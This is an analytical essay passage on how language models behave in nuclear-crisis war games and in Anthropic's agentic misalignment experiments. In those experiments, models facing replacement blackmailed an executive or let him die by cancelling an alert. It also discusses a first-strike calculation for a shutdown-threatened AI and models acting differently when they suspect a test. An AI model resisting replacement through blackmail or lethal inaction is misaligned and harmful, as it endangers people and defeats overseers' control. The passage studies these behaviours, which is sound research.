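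No model made even a minimal concession in about 650 choices. Bargaining theory suggests that a losing side should often prefer a bad deal to a damaging fight. But every game had a winner and a loser, so a model that played only to win would have gained little by conceding. After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents reduced their aggression only 25 percent of the time.

Payne also found that models playing both rising and declining powers argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, as Fearon and Powell's work predicts. But the prompts may have suggested some of the models' reasoning, which weakens this evidence. One such scenario told the player that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated the phrase in its reasoning. Similarly, Gemini praised its own unpredictability after reading a description of its character as unpredictable.

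Jensen and colleagues tested advice on single decisions instead of whole games. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios involving nuclear-armed states and asked what a given state should do. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average was 31 percent for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

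The models gave the same answer in all five attempts at a question only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended nuclear action in some attempts and something else in others. A model could have preferences and still vary its answers. For example, a quantal-response player that chose the better of two options 73 percent of the time would give five identical answers in only 21 percent of cases. But one run is not enough evidence to describe a model as peaceful or aggressive.

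In these simulations, the language model advises a state or plays its leader, and the payoffs belong to that state. A model that recommends a nuclear strike has not turned against the people it works for, and may be trying to serve them. The results help show whether models think ahead or anticipate their opponents, but they are much weaker evidence of what an AI would do if its own future were at stake.

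### Threatening a model with replacement

Anthropic studied that question in 2025 with experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment. In the best-known one, a model managing email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

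In a more extreme scenario, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most models were willing to do so, although Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". LawAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 let him die 94 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. Both models faced the same situation, so an analyst can't predict their conduct from the threat alone and would also need to know how much weight each model gave to the harm.

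High rates of blackmail are consistent with the theory of first strikes. If shutdown is certain, an attack is worthwhile under Saklakov's formula with a discount factor of 0.99 as long as the AI loses less than 98 steps' worth of reward by attacking. The experimenters had also removed the ethical alternatives. Anthropic says that models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any, and chose harm when these were closed off. An aggrieved AI would therefore be less dangerous if it had a harmless way to object that might work.

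One result fits the theory less well. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, as saying that a conflict between the model's goals and its developers' was enough on its own to cause harmful behaviour, and so was a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy. An AI that cared only about its goals would have no reason to prevent its replacement by a model with the same goals. Blackmail in that case suggests that the model gave some weight to its own survival or acted for reasons other than its goals.

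Lynch also says that he revised hundreds of prompts to make Claude resort to blackmail. The high rates therefore show that there are situations in which models do this, but not how common those situations are. The same prompts also led other companies' models to blackmail, though he had not designed them for those models. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and Payne's and Affonso's results suggest that another model in the same position could behave very differently.

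### Staged tests and familiar stories

All these experiments use invented situations, which a model may recognise as tests. *GT-HarmBench* used another model to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this recognition, and found them in only 0.34 percent of cases on average. This method can't detect a suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

Suspicion of a test was linked to a larger difference in behavior in the blackmail experiment. In one variant, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the conclusion caused the difference, staged experiments could understate the danger. But the runs were grouped by Claude's own conclusions, and whatever led it to call some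 of them tests might also have made it less inclined to blackmail the executive.

A model might also be imitating fiction, since its training data include many stories in which an AI fights the people who want to turn it off. An executive with a secret affair is a familiar character in such stories. LawAI instead holds that incentives best explain the models' conduct, though it does not claim that the models have true intentions.

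A common reply is that comparisons between conditions are still informative. If imitation or suspicion raised the rate of blackmail equally in every condition, any remaining difference would come from what the experimenters changed. That is true, but a threat of replacement gives the model a reason to resist and also makes the situation more like a story about an AI that resists, so the effect of imitation may not be equal across conditions.

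Researchers can separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of the story by changing only one of them. For example, they could keep the story and lower the chance that blackmail would succeed from 90 to 5 percent. A model that responds to payoffs should then blackmail less often, while one acting out a familiar plot might not change at all.

Researchers can also keep a game's payoffs the same and change how it is presented. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a crisis between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. In the final round, a nuclear strike wins the game with no risk of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended the strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English, although the payoffs were identical.

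A model that imitates a hostile AI can do as much damage as one that has reasons of its own, because a blackmail email does the same harm either way. But to predict what the imitator will do, an analyst would need to know which stories its situation resembles, and a table of payoffs doesn't include that.
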